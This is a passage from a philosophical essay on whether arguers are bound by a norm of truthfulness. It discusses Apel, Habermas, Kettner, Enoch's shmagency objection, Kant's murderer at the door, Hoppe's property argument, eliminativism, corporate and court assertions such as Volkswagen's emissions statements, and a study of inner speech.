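Line 3 follows from Rähme's definition, by which denying a statement is performatively inconsistent for every speaker only if the statement follows from the fact that somebody asserts something. People do assert things, so any such statement is true. If his definition is right, the step that worried Stroud is easy, and the hard part is showing that denying the norm is performatively inconsistent. That would require showing that the wrongness of lying follows from the mere fact that people make assertions. Cuneo believes something like this, but his argument has a gap where it moves from norms of speech to moral norms.

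The claim would be easier to defend if it meant only that a speaker who denies the norm has committed herself to accepting it. But line 2 of the first version would then be doubtful, because people can act against their commitments. A man who promises two friends to have dinner with each of them on the same evening has made both promises. Similarly, the poker woman could be committed to truthfulness and still assert that lying is fine.

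Rähme himself doubts that the argument has any true instances. His example of a moral statement is that humanity is morally valuable, and he says it would be surprising, to say the least, if this followed from someone asserting something. He concludes that whether moral arguments of this type succeed depends on whether the theory of assertion behind them is correct.

### If arguers make norms valid

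Kettner responds to Stroud by denying that, for the norms of discourse, there is a gap between a norm one must accept and a norm that binds. He thinks validity is "nothing over and above" what people construct by making and testing claims together under suitable conditions. He calls this view discursive constructivism.

A group's agreement on a claim doesn't make the claim valid. Many physicists believed Schön's results at first, and they were wrong. Kettner allows that in empirical arguments, what is valid for us can differ from what is simply valid. But he thinks this difference disappears for norms that discourse presupposes. Anyone who doubts such a norm in a way that could matter has to argue, and arguing requires acknowledging the norm. Kettner calls this the retorsive condition, and holds that it makes no sense to ask whether a norm that meets it is *really* valid.

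Money works a little like this. If everyone in a country accepts its banknotes, it would be odd to ask whether they are really money, because being accepted is what makes them money. One might object that morality is different, since nearly everyone in some ancient cities accepted slavery and it was still wrong. Kettner can reply that nobody *had* to accept slavery, because people could question it without relying on it, and eventually did.

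Kettner's position also avoids one half of Stroud's dilemma, the objection that idealism would make a transcendental argument redundant. Constructivism about validity doesn't specify which norms are valid, so Kettner still needs a transcendental argument to identify the norms that arguers can't avoid acknowledging.

It is less clear why having to acknowledge a norm should make it valid. If a drug left everybody unable to doubt that Tuesdays are unlucky, that would not make them unlucky. Kettner excludes such cases by requiring a good reason why nobody can validly reject the norm, which mere blindness or inability does not provide. His reason is that any doubt that could make a difference in discourse already relies on the norm. This explains why the norm cannot be successfully challenged in discourse, but it is not a reason in the norm's favour. Similarly, a football goal still counts if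 players complain only after the match, even if the scorer was offside.

Kettner could say that football has television replays, but nobody can review the norms of discourse from outside discourse. That is true if rejecting a norm always means arguing against it. It would then be reasonable to say that the norm is valid for arguers and stop there.

None of this helps unless truthfulness meets the retorsive condition. A general norm of truthfulness seems not to meet it, since the two lawyers could discuss bad faith without trusting each other. The narrower norm that participants should say truthfully whether they are convinced is a better candidate, because the aim of Kettner's discourse depends on it.

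### Agents and shmagents

A rule that partly defines an activity normally binds only people who have a reason to take part. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, contrasts what one ought to do according to the rules of chess with what one ought to do without qualification. Constitutivists such as Korsgaard and the American philosopher David Velleman hope to find unqualified norms in what it takes to be an agent, someone who acts for reasons. In Korsgaard's version, to act is to constitute oneself, which roughly means making oneself into a unified person who can be the author of her actions.

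Enoch objected to this strategy in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006). He imagines a shmagent, who behaves much like an agent but lacks whatever aim is supposed to be constitutive of agency. When Korsgaard tells the shmagent that nobody can act without aiming at self-constitution, the shmagent replies, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like", and asks why it matters whether those movements count as actions. To answer, Korsgaard would need a reason to be an agent, and that reason couldn't come from the norms of agency alone.

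The poker woman can respond in the same way. If philosophers convince her that truthfulness is part of arguing, she can say she is content to be a "shmarguer". A shmarguer offers reasons, listens to objections and changes her mind when the objections are good, but sometimes says things she doesn't believe.

Velleman and Ferrero reply that agency differs from chess because nobody can stand outside it and ask for a reason to enter. Ferrero identifies two differences. Agency has the widest jurisdiction of any activity, since playing chess, running a business and deciding to give up either are all ways of acting for reasons. It is also closed under reflection, which means that people who ask whether they should be agents exercise agency in asking, whereas a chess player can consider whether chess is worth her time without playing it. Even a patient who agrees to a general anaesthetic, and so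 gives up agency for a few hours, exercises agency in making that decision.

On this view, a shmagent who asks why she should be an agent is already an agent. Ferrero accepts that some beings really are indifferent to the standards of agency, but they don't ask for reasons. If one of them happened to produce the sounds of Enoch's speech, that would be no more of a challenge to the view than a parrot reciting the speech.

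Enoch had considered this reply. If agency is a game he can't escape, he says, "I can certainly play it half-heartedly, indeed under protest". Having no choice about playing a game doesn't give someone a reason to care about winning it. Ferrero answers that someone forced at gunpoint to play chess may only pretend to play. But pretending, he says, is something people do intentionally and for reasons, so anyone who pretends to be an agent is one.

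Enoch's objection also doesn't require a real shmagent, because he regards a sceptical challenge as a conflict among our own beliefs, which needs resolving even if no sceptic exists. He returned to the comparison with scepticism about knowledge in *Shmagency Revisited* (2010). Ferrero concedes that inescapability leaves some sceptics unrefuted, and that his argument may be modest in Stroud's sense. He considers that good enough, because it would mean that the sceptic can't persuade anyone who reasons properly.

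Other philosophers doubt that the dispute should depend on whether people can escape agency. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norm comes from. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* holds that agency could give agents reasons to act even if they had no reason to be agents. That seems possible, since a man who becomes a father by accident has excellent reasons to feed the child even if he had no reason to become a father. Similarly, the poker woman could have duties as an arguer without any duty to argue. But the father's reasons come from the child's needs, not from the definition of a father. By analogy, her duty to be truthful would come from what her hearers need or are entitled to, which she disputes.

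### Whether argument is as inescapable as agency

Even if Ferrero is right about agency, argument differs from it in both respects. Argument doesn't have the widest jurisdiction, since people cook and garden without arguing, and they can deceive each other for good reasons. Pujol was fully exercising his agency when he wrote his false reports.

The closure of argument is more promising for Apel, because two people who debate whether they should ever debate are already debating. In his view, someone who considers the question alone is debating it in her head. But the castaway can consider it without asserting anything to anyone. Although she can't avoid the norms of reasoning, she can follow them without being truthful to other people.

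Ferrero builds something like argument into agency. By his definition, full agents can give reasons for what they do and ask others for theirs. If this is part of agency, and agency is inescapable, then anyone who asks why she should argue already has some capacity for argument. But his definition doesn't mention sincerity. A bank clerk who has stolen from the till can falsely tell his manager that he left early to see a dentist, then ask why the safe was open. He has still given a reason and asked for one, as the definition requires.

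The biggest difference between shmagents and shmarguers is in how closely we should expect them to resemble agents and arguers. Ferrero finds it puzzling that Enoch's shmagents are supposed to live much as agents do. If they really didn't care about acting for reasons, he sees no reason to expect their behaviour to look like ours, except by an extraordinary coincidence. Shmarguers are quite common, and their resemblance to earnest arguers is easy to explain. Barristers present arguments they may not believe, and lobbyists do the same with fewer rules. Both need most of the skills that earnest arguers need, and lobbyists, at least, often want to pass for earnest arguers.

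So the poker woman can ask why she should be an arguer and not a shmarguer, and she doesn't need to leave agency or give up reasoning to ask it. Apel could insist that her question is itself earnest argument, and it may be, since she presumably wants a sincere answer. But asking it earnestly doesn't commit her to being earnest next week, when she has a debate to win. Enoch's objection is therefore more damaging to a norm of arguing than to a norm of agency.

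### What people would lose

Kettner takes up Enoch's objection and asks what is bad about contradicting oneself performatively. His first answer is that people who do it willingly lose their standing as partners whom others ought to treat as equals in argument. His second answer, for those who don't mind that, is that if everyone were permitted to contradict themselves in this way, argument would turn into "schmargumentation". People would then lose their only impartial means of settling which claims are justified, and could no longer keep improving their shared stock of reasons. He says that nobody could have a good reason to accept this loss, even if someone were willing to.

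Loss of standing is a real penalty for people who openly deny the norms of discourse, but it is much less of a threat to liars, who hide what they are doing. Schön had more standing than most physicists his age until others examined his graphs. Kettner could say that a liar has forfeited his standing even if nobody has noticed. That may be true, but a liar who doesn't care about the norm won't care about forfeiting his standing if everyone still treats him the same.

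Losing the practice of argument would be a disaster, because juries, laboratories and parliaments all depend on people being able to settle some questions by reasoning. Almost everybody has an interest in preserving it. But one person's lies are very unlikely to destroy it, so Kettner would need a principle of fairness like Berstler's, or some other moral premise, to get from the value of argument to a duty for each arguer.

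Kettner's second answer also changes the kind of argument he is making. Enoch said that the norms of an activity bind people only if they have a reason to take part in it, and Kettner now gives a reason to take part in argument, which is that we would be much worse off without it. This is a good reason, and the poker woman may well accept it. But if truthfulness binds her because argument is valuable, its authority doesn't come from her presupposing it, and a utilitarian could have told her the same thing without mentioning presuppositions.

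Kettner might reply that valuing argument, unlike valuing chess, is not optional, because people need argument to find out what is valuable. This need gives each person a reason to want argument to continue and to want other people to be truthful, and a somewhat weaker reason to be truthful herself.

### Making shared norms explicit

Hegel mocked Kant's plan to investigate the conditions of knowledge before claiming to know anything. He compared it to resolving to learn to swim before going into the water, because an investigation of knowledge already relies on knowledge. Apel faces a similar difficulty. He has to argue to show what arguers must presuppose, and his readers can follow him only if they accept the standards of argument he is trying to justify. He counts this circularity in his favour, but it means he cannot convince anyone who doesn't already accept those standards.

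One response is that such arguments could help people recognise what they already accept, rather than serve as proofs. Socrates claimed to do this when he called himself a midwife to other people's ideas. On this explicative view, Apel and his readers already share some ethical norms. For example, they take one another's objections seriously and expect honest answers. Apel shows his readers how much of what they do depends on these norms. A scientist who has never thought about the ethics of her profession may realise from reading him that she relies on her colleagues' honesty every time she cites their measurements.

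*Transcendental pragmatics*, a history of the approach that Apel and Habermas developed, offers some support for this view. It presents their work as a response to the Second World War and the Nazi period, and says that it makes sense primarily to people who face the same challenges. During the war, Apel saw a civilisation break down on the Eastern Front, while the American philosopher Richard Rorty was looking for wild orchids. It isn't surprising that Apel wanted principles that nobody could reject, and that Rorty later thought we could manage without them. *Transcendental pragmatics* keeps the idea of necessary presuppositions but proposes examining many cases separately, because some denials are more absurd than others, and the presuppositions they conflict with may differ in kind and in how firmly they hold.

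If the explicative view is right, step 4 is unnecessary for most people. They already accept the norm of truthfulness, along with much else in ordinary morality, and it binds them for that reason rather than because they have to accept it. The argument makes this acceptance explicit and sometimes shows that the norm applies more widely than they had noticed. For people who don't share the norm, there is nothing to make explicit.

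Which group the poker woman belongs to depends partly on her own attitudes. She says that debaters who fall for a lie have no grounds for complaint. Suppose a colleague persuades her to change a medical treatment by citing a trial he made up, and she finds out. If she is only annoyed with herself for being careless, as she would be after losing a hand of poker, she means what she says. If she is indignant with him, she has probably accepted the norm all along, and someone can point this out to her without claiming that every possible reasoner must feel the same.

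## Whether the norm holds outside argument

The colleague who made up a medical trial was lying in an argument. People tell most of their lies outside arguments, to customers, relatives and tax inspectors. According to step 5, the norm of truthfulness applies there too.

Even then the norm would cover only what people say, so someone who stays silent doesn't break it. Neither does a poker player who raises on a bad hand, because a raise is a bet, not an assertion. A sergeant who orders his men to dig a trench he considers useless hasn't told them it is useful, and even in Habermas's wider sense of truthfulness he is sincere as long as he wants them to dig. But a carpet seller who, when haggling, says he can't go below 400 euros although he would take 300 has said something he believes to be false. If step 5 allows no exceptions, he has broken the norm, even though his customer probably expected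 the false claim and may have lied about her own budget.

### The reach of argument

Habermas denies that the unavoidable rules of discourse directly regulate what people do outside it. *O debate Habermas versus Apel sobre a ética do discurso* (Velasco, 2020) sets out Habermas's reasons. People in a discourse have put off acting while they examine a claim, whereas moral questions come up in daily life before anyone philosophises about them. Participants can connect the rules of argument with moral duties only if they have already learned what it is to have a duty by growing up among other people.

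Apel considers this objection in his essay in Benhabib and Dallmayr's collection. He grants that argument free of strategic aims is an idealisation, which he traces to Socrates' quarrel with the Sophists. But he thinks people can justify disputed claims only by argument, whatever activity the claims come from. If the carpet turns out to have a hidden tear, buyer and seller can fight or strike a bargain, but they can find out who is right only by arguing. Apel adds that anyone who seriously asks whether ethics is binding already wants argument to settle such conflicts. In a later passage that Werner quotes, Apel says that arguers share responsibility for uncovering problems that discussion could resolve, for bringing that discussion about and for solving the problems.

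Apel may be right that every dispute can be taken up in argument, but it doesn't follow that the rules of argument already applied where the dispute arose. When a court rules on a sale made in a car park, witnesses must tell the court the truth about it, but this doesn't mean the buyer and seller were under oath when they made the sale.

Velasco thinks that Apel and Habermas treat two questions as one. One is whether Apel's method can establish what arguers must presuppose. Habermas treats its results as hypotheses and wants to check them against cases. Velasco sides with Apel here, because it makes little sense to show that nobody can deny a presupposition without contradiction and then look for facts that might refute it. A philosopher may still be mistaken about a presupposition, but the way to show this is to deny it without contradicting oneself. The poker woman comes close to doing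 this with truthfulness, so Apel could be right about the method and wrong about this result.

Velasco sides with Habermas on the other question, whether such presuppositions create moral obligations. Physicists may have to treat one another as equals when they discuss physics, but that doesn't settle how they should behave at home. A discussion of what is morally right might commit people to more, such as weighing everybody's interests impartially. But a sceptic who doubts that reasons can justify moral norms isn't taking part in that kind of discussion. He wants a theoretical reason to join it, and Apel can't give him one by pointing to what its participants accept.

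### Walking away

According to Werner, Karl-Heinz Ilting understood the rules of argument as advice for people who want to argue. On that view, the rules don't apply to a man who plans to fell trees on the edge of his land and refuses to discuss it with his neighbours. Apel's followers reply that he is still arguing, if only with himself, when he asks whether he had a good reason to refuse. Audun Øfsti, one of these followers, compares argument in this respect to conscience, since keeping quiet doesn't free anyone from the need to justify himself.

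Albrecht Wellmer accepted that even a solitary thinker should not suppress objections, but he denied that this settles when, with whom or about what anyone has to argue. In his view, the rules of argument can't be rules for starting or stopping one. This is awkward for rights within an argument, because a speaker with no obligation to continue can grant her opponent a right to answer and then leave before he does. Wellmer concluded that where people do have an obligation to start or continue an argument, it comes from ordinary morality.

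Werner replies that people can never be sure they have thought of every good objection, so anyone who cares about being right has some obligation to listen to others, though other duties may outweigh it. This seems correct about the man with the trees, who may not know that the roots hold up his neighbours' bank. But this is an obligation to get his own beliefs right, and he could meet it in full and still lie to his neighbours about when he would start cutting.

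Someone who leaves an argument and says nothing still complies with a norm of truthfulness, because they tell no lies. The harder case is someone who leaves the argument but keeps talking.

### Honest with colleagues, dishonest with customers

A used-car dealer meets two partners every Monday to decide which cars to buy. When they argue, each says what he really thinks of an engine and changes his mind when the others give him good reasons, since otherwise they would all lose money. On Tuesday the dealer lies to a customer about a car's previous owners.

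What he accepted on Monday does not seem to forbid this, but Werner argues that it does. He holds that an action is justified only if its maxim, the principle behind it, could win agreement in an argument open to everyone. A maxim like "I will lie whenever it is to my advantage" conflicts with the rules of argument, so Werner thinks nobody can even propose it for justification there. Acting on it is therefore wrong in any setting, unless something more important outweighs the wrong.

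At most, this argument works against someone who would lie anywhere. The dealer's narrower maxim is to lie to customers and be honest with his partners. He can state it, defend it sincerely and listen carefully to objections. The maxim doesn't conflict with the rules of discourse, because it requires him to follow them whenever he takes part in discourse.

Werner could answer that an argument open to everyone has to include the customers, who would surely never agree to the maxim. But then the objection to the lie is that the people it harms could not accept it. This is close to Habermas's test (U), and hardly anyone believes that (U) follows from the rules of argument alone. Such a test also gives different results from a general norm of truthfulness. Poker players can honestly agree before a game that everyone may bluff, and traders in a bazaar might make the same agreement about opening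 prices.

At most, then, people could carry over from argument into the rest of life a duty to act in ways they could defend to those affected. The dealer would violate this duty, but the carpet seller probably would not if his customer knows the custom. The duty would also be a problem for the poker woman, because her hearers have not agreed to let debaters bluff them.

*Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas* suggests another way to apply the norm to the dealer. It describes argument as a power to change people's convictions about which reasons are good, and treats discourse ethics as a minimal morality for using that power. When the dealer says that the car has had one owner, he gives his customer a reason to buy it. On this view, one could say that he is still engaged in argument on Tuesday and is abusing it. That fairly describes much sales talk, and it fits the lobbyist too. It doesn't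 fit lies that offer nobody a reason for anything, such as telling a bore at a party that one has enjoyed the conversation.

### The murderer at the door

Edwards (2008), in *Truthiness and Consequences in the Public Use of Reason*, identifies Kant's most influential discussion of lying as the 1797 article "Of a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy". In its central example, a murderer asks you whether the friend he is pursuing is hiding in your house. The writer Benjamin Constant had argued that people owe the truth only to those who have a right to it, which a murderer does not. Kant answered that when you cannot avoid making a statement, you owe it to everyone to be truthful, however much harm that does. If you lie and say your friend has gone out, but he has in fact slipped out unnoticed and the murderer meets him in the street and kills him, Kant thinks you are responsible for his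 death.

Kant restricts the duty of truthfulness to statements one cannot avoid making, so some householders can avoid both lying and helping the murderer by saying nothing. Silence doesn't help if the murderer would take it for a yes.

Apel rejects Kant's strictness about lying. In his essay in Benhabib and Dallmayr's collection, he says that people responsible for protecting a person, a family or a state can hardly count on their opponents never to lie. In disarmament talks, for example, two negotiators may both sincerely accept the ethics of discourse, but neither can be certain that the other does, so it would be irresponsible for either to rely on it. Apel also points out that free discussion depends on authorities with some power to give orders, such as a chairperson who keeps the meeting orderly and a state that protects it.

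Apel therefore divided his theory into two stages. In later essays, he connects one with the ideal community of arguers and the other with the real one, where an ethics of responsibility has to supplement strict duties. Cenci explains that Apel added a principle of "complementation" to Kant's principle of universalization because he thought an ethics of good intentions could not deal with responsibility. In his view, people may speak and act strategically where others will not reciprocate, but they have a long-term duty to help create conditions in which everyone can settle conflicts by argument.

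This is a sensible view of murderers, and it also distinguishes fairly well between Pujol and the dealer. Pujol deceived a regime that had suppressed free argument, and his lies helped to defeat it. The dealer doesn't have this excuse, because his customer was willing to deal honestly with him.

However, it means giving up step 5 as it stands. Apel can still say that truthfulness binds people whenever they argue, and the murderer isn't arguing, since he only wants to know where his victim is. But under step 5 the norm holds in all communication, and Apel now adds a duty to work towards a world in which people could safely follow that norm. A negotiator who lies about how many missiles his country has, to win time for a better treaty, may be fulfilling this duty by breaking the norm.

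The allowance is also hard to limit. If people may lie whenever they can't be certain the other side will be honest, they may always lie, because nobody is ever certain. Apel would have to specify how much doubt justifies a lie and how much has to be at stake. The presuppositions of argument don't answer either question, so he would have to rely on ordinary moral judgement about risk and harm.

Habermas can permit the lie without a second stage. The rule of truthfulness in discourse never applied to the conversation at the door. Habermas does hold that a householder who says "He isn't here" vouches for her truthfulness, but only a moral norm could make it wrong to vouch falsely, and people who discussed the matter might well agree on a norm that allows this lie. *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas* reports Apel's objection that (U) would be acceptable only in a world where people routinely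 settled all their moral disputes by argument. Apel has a point, since (U) tests a norm by what would happen if everyone observed it, and the householder is facing a man who won't. But people can also agree on norms for dealing with those who break norms, as they do when they write laws on self-defence.

### Hoppe's argument for private property

The German economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe, who wrote his doctorate under Habermas, used the same method to defend an uncompromising form of capitalism. His argument, which he published in "The Ultimate Justification of the Private Property Ethic" (1988) and developed in later books, goes roughly like this:

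1. People can justify a norm only by arguing for it.
2. Nobody can argue without exclusive control of his or her own body.
3. So whoever argues accepts that each person has a right to this control.
4. Nobody could stay alive to argue without using other things, such as food and a place to stand, so people must be able to acquire a right to things by being the first to use them.
5. So anyone who argues against private property commits a performative contradiction.

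Hoppe concludes that taxation violates people's rights. Apel had used the same method to derive a duty to attend to everyone's needs. Each thought nobody could deny his conclusion without contradiction, but at least one of them was wrong.

Line 3 moves from a fact to a right. A woman must control her tongue to argue, but she needn't hold any view about who is entitled to control it. Even if people who invite others to argue do recognise some right to be left alone in the meantime, that right need last only as long as the argument. Robert Murphy and Gene Callahan added in a 2006 critique that it would cover only the parts of the body that debaters need, such as the brain, and not the legs. A visitor who argues with a prisoner about whether his sentence is just doesn't contradict herself by thinking he should stay in prison.

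Line 4 has a similar fault. Debaters need to have eaten breakfast, but they don't need to have owned it, since guests can argue after eating their host's food.

Hoppe could reply that people argue about what they may do afterwards, so the rights they accept must last beyond the argument. But a family deciding who should inherit a house may need a rule that everyone speaks in turn, and that rule doesn't require them to take turns living in the house.

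The argument for truthfulness avoids the fault in line 3, at least in that form, because it can start from a norm. Earnest arguers do seem to expect honest verdicts and honest testimony from one another, whereas their control of their own tongues is only a fact about them. But extending the argument to the rest of life fails at the same point as Hoppe's extension, because it also treats something people need while they argue as something they owe one another all the time.

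A defender of Apel could point out that arguments depend on what people said beforehand. Physicists rely on laboratory notebooks, historians on letters and juries on what witnesses told the police, so lies told outside argument often end up being used in one. This gives people who keep records a good reason to be truthful in them. But arguers only need a reliable supply of truthful reports, and they can get it without a rule that covers every remark anyone makes. When a guest falsely tells her host that she loves a vase, for example, the lie is unlikely to harm any later argument.

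## Subjects without beliefs or inner speech

The guest can praise the vase insincerely only because she has an opinion of it. The argument for truthfulness assumes that speakers have opinions, and it also requires them to have several other abilities.

| Step | What it demands of a subject |
|---|---|
| 1. The subject reasons, and cannot rationally deny it | Drawing conclusions, and recognising that it is oneself who draws them |
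| 2. Reasoning depends on argument with other possible speakers | Treating one's conclusions as open to objection and, in Apel's version, holding some kind of inner dialogue |
| 3. Such argument requires accepting a norm of truthfulness | Beliefs that one's words can match or fail to match, and the ability to accept a norm |
| 4. Whoever must accept the norm is bound by it | The ability to follow the norm or break it |
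| 5. The norm holds in all communication | Speech outside argument |

The first step requires a first-person point of view. The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag. He knew that somebody was making a mess, but he did not see to his own bag until he realised that he was that shopper. Similarly, a woman who notices that some speaker is denying what all speakers presuppose has no reason to take anything back until she realises that she is that speaker.

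A subject can have beliefs or inner dialogue without having both. A company's managers may argue over a decision for weeks, yet many philosophers doubt that the company itself believes anything. This is a problem for step 3, since truthfulness is a match between speech and belief. Some people report having firm opinions but no inner voice, which is a problem for Apel's version of step 2.

### Asserting that there are no beliefs

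Some philosophers think nobody has beliefs. Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism*, argues that explaining people by their beliefs and desires relies on an old and poor folk theory of how the mind works. He expects a mature science of the brain to abandon beliefs, as chemistry abandoned the spirits of alchemy. If he is right, nobody has ever been truthful or untruthful. Nobody has accepted a norm either, since accepting something is the same sort of mental state as believing it.

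Critics reply that this view refutes itself. The common version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, is that people must believe what they assert, so anyone who asserts that there are no beliefs has at least one. In the slightly different version Churchland knew, a statement is meaningless noise unless it expresses a belief and an intention to communicate. If there are no such states, the statement that there are none is meaningless, and so it isn't true.

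The common version assumes that speakers believe whatever they assert, but liars assert things they don't believe. The critic can instead use the weaker premise that only a creature with some beliefs can assert anything. This may be true, since even liars need beliefs in order to lie. By Rähme's definition, denying that one has any beliefs would then be performatively inconsistent for every speaker.

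Churchland answers that such an argument is no stronger than its extra assumptions, which come from a theory of meaning that already includes beliefs. He compares his critics to someone who defends vital spirit, the substance that supposedly made bodies alive. The defender says that a man who denies that vital spirit exists must have none himself, so he must be dead, and dead men make no meaningful statements. But the man is alive, and the defender has merely assumed that vital spirit keeps him alive. Likewise, an eliminativist thinks that whatever people do when they assert something, beliefs have no part in it.

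The comparison rebuts the charge of self-refutation, but it doesn't settle whether beliefs are like vital spirit. Biologists gave up vital spirit without giving up the distinction between the living and the dead. If a belief is a hidden structure in the brain that resembles a sentence, scientists may well find that there are no beliefs. Daniel Dennett and others think that having a belief depends more on what a person is disposed to do. Having a belief would then be more like being alive than like having a vital spirit. A discovery about the used-car dealer's neurons is unlikely to change the fact that he knows which logbook to hide from his customer.

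Paul Boghossian has a more careful version of the charge, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Some eliminativists argue that no state of the brain is *about* anything. Boghossian replies that their arguments apply equally to sentences. But if sentences aren't about anything, nothing could make them true or false, and the eliminativist can't say that the sentence "People have beliefs" is false. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey answer that this still assumes that sentences get their meaning from the conditions under which they are true, and an eliminativist would need some other theory of language. They think the difficulty of finding one makes eliminativism implausible, though not incoherent. That seems right, and it means the best case against eliminativism is ordinary evidence that people have beliefs.

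### What could replace truthfulness

Churchland describes three possible futures without beliefs. In the first, scientists describe each person's mental state as a complicated solid in a space of four or five dimensions. A sentence that the person confidently accepts is a one-dimensional projection of this solid, like a shadow in Plato's cave. The obvious successor to truthfulness here would be to say only sentences that one's present state projects. The dealer's brain must somehow register that the car has had four owners, and "This car has had one owner" would not be a projection of that state.

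In the second future, people replace natural language with a more powerful system whose strings are neither true nor false. It is hard to say what would count as sincerity for them. In the third, people stop talking because transmitters link their brains directly. Churchland points out that the cable between the two halves of one brain has about 200 million fibres and can carry at least 200 million bits a second, while spoken English carries fewer than 500. Libraries would hold recordings of brain activity, with no sentences or arguments in them. People could presumably still doctor a recording, but a rule against that would be more like the rule against forging photographs than the rule against lying.

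Churchland thinks norms would survive and people would restate them in the terms of the new science. But Apel could not simply reuse his argument, because he derives the norm of truthfulness from what people presuppose when they assert something. He would have to ask again what users of the new system presuppose, and the answer might be different.

### Spokespeople, companies and courts

In October 2003 the White House press secretary, Scott McClellan, told reporters that two senior officials, Karl Rove and Lewis Libby, had not been involved in leaking the identity of a CIA officer. Both had discussed her with journalists. McClellan later wrote that he had unknowingly passed on false information. If the assertion was his own, it was truthful. But he was speaking for the White House, and reporters wanted to know what the White House knew, so his own sincerity mattered little. Similarly, a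 press officer who privately doubts her firm's sales forecast usually isn't lying when she announces it.

It is harder to say what an organisation believes. In 2014 American regulators began asking Volkswagen why its diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. The company blamed technical problems. In September 2015 it admitted that software in the cars detected the official test and cleaned up the exhaust only during it. Some engineers had known this for years, but most of the company's several hundred thousand employees had not, so it is unclear whether Volkswagen believed its own explanation.

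The philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds that a group believes something when its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body. Lackey objects that this makes it too easy for groups to avoid lying. On Gilbert's view, if a tobacco company's directors jointly committed to the position that smoking is harmless, the company would believe it and so would be sincere in saying it. American courts have sometimes used a different standard, which combines what individual employees know. In 1987 an appeals court upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England after the trial judge told the jury that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew. By that standard, a bank can know something that no employee has worked out, and an employee can deny it in good faith.

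Some courts make statements that don't match anyone's beliefs. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages for breaking a contract, and he owes them only if the answer to each of three questions is yes.

| | Was the contract valid? | Did he do what it forbids? | Did his conduct cause the loss? | Does he owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judge B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
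| Judge C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the court votes on each question separately, it will order the defendant to pay, although all three judges think he owes nothing. Nobody would call the judgment a lie, even if they objected to this way of voting. On appeal, the defendant's lawyers will attack the court's reasons, and it won't matter whether any judge privately agreed with the result.

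### Brandom's score

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the American philosopher Robert Brandom gives an account of assertion that suits such speakers well. He describes conversation as a "game of giving and asking for reasons" in which everyone keeps score of what the others are committed and entitled to claim. When Volkswagen said that a technical fault was causing the pollution, its score changed in several ways:

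- It became committed to its claim and to whatever follows from it, such as that repairing the fault would reduce the pollution.
- It lost its entitlement to any incompatible claim, such as that the cars were working as designed.
- It became responsible for defending the claim if anyone gave a good reason to doubt it.
- Other people could repeat the claim and refer anyone who questioned it to Volkswagen.

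The regulators held Volkswagen to these commitments without needing a theory of what a company believes. After Volkswagen recalled the cars for a repair, the regulators tested them again and found that the pollution was still far too high. They kept asking for an explanation until the company had none left and confessed.

Brandom also explains belief in terms of the commitments that people undertake by asserting things, whereas most philosophers explain assertion as the expression of a belief. In his view, asserting something requires understanding what follows from it, so a parrot that says "That's red" whenever it sees something red asserts nothing. It doesn't understand, for instance, that the thing is coloured and isn't green. A company understands such consequences through its staff.

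Most norms of communication therefore survive when the speaker has no beliefs, because they compare what it says with something else:

| Norm | What one compares the assertion with | Does it need the speaker to have beliefs? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer challenges | The reasons the speaker can give | No |
| Be consistent | The speaker's other assertions | No |
| Retract what turns out to be wrong | The facts as they now appear | No |
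| Be truthful | What the speaker believes | Yes |

Retraction is a less obvious case than the others. The duty to correct an honest mistake, which Icard and colleagues add to their model, depends on the speaker having changed its mind. But they also cite a norm from the philosopher John MacFarlane that doesn't mention belief and requires a speaker to take back an assertion that is not true as assessed from the speaker's present situation. They also mention a professional rule that requires American lawyers to correct a false statement of important fact or law that they have made to a court. The falsehood triggers that duty too, although lawyers break the rule only if they knowingly leave the statement uncorrected.

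A charge of performative contradiction can also apply to a speaker without beliefs. Rähme distinguishes between being unable to disbelieve something and being unable to deny it. The first applies only to believers. The second depends on what asserting involves, so a company that announced that it never asserts anything would defeat itself just as a person would. But if a company has no beliefs, it doesn't contradict itself by denying a duty to say only what it believes, because the duty would have nothing to apply to.

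People called Volkswagen's explanation a lie with good reason. The company had built and sold cars with software for hiding pollution, which a firm surprised by a technical fault would not have done. So one can replace truthfulness with a norm that speakers should say only what fits their own conduct. Habermas already thought conduct was the only evidence of a person's sincerity. But this norm is weaker than truthfulness, because a body that makes a single statement and never acts on the matter can't break it, even though a person could lie in the same circumstances.

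Perhaps companies and courts can argue only because the people in them have beliefs. An employee, for example, has to understand the regulator's question before the company can answer it. This is a fair objection to the claim that argument could go on with no believers anywhere, but it doesn't restore step 3. The judges in the example reason with the parties and explain their decision, and the court takes part in argument without having a belief for its judgment to match.

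### People with little or no inner speech

Apel follows Plato in describing solitary thought as a conversation with oneself. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) used a questionnaire with a similar item, which asks people how far they agree that they think problems through by silently talking to themselves, and the answers vary considerably. From 1,037 people who had filled in the questionnaire, the psychologists recruited 47 who reported a lot of inner speech and 46 who reported little, and gave them four tasks. Participants saw five words and then typed them in order; judged whether the names of two pictured objects rhymed; switched between adding 3 and subtracting 3; and judged whether two silhouettes of cats or dogs were the same.

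| Task | More inner speech | Less inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the right place, out of 5 (unrelated words) | 4.19 | 3.69 |
| Words in the right place, out of 5 (similar-sounding words) | 3.43 | 3.02 |
| Rhymes with similar spelling, such as "sock" and "clock" | 92.0% | 84.5% |
| Rhymes with different spelling, such as "drawer" and "door" | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Switching between adding and subtracting without a cue | 94.6% | 93.2% |
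| Judging silhouettes | 95.6% | 95.5% |

People with less inner speech did worse on the memory and rhyming tasks but did not differ reliably from other participants on the other two. The gaps disappeared among participants who said they had talked aloud during the task, so using words apparently helped, whether silently or aloud.

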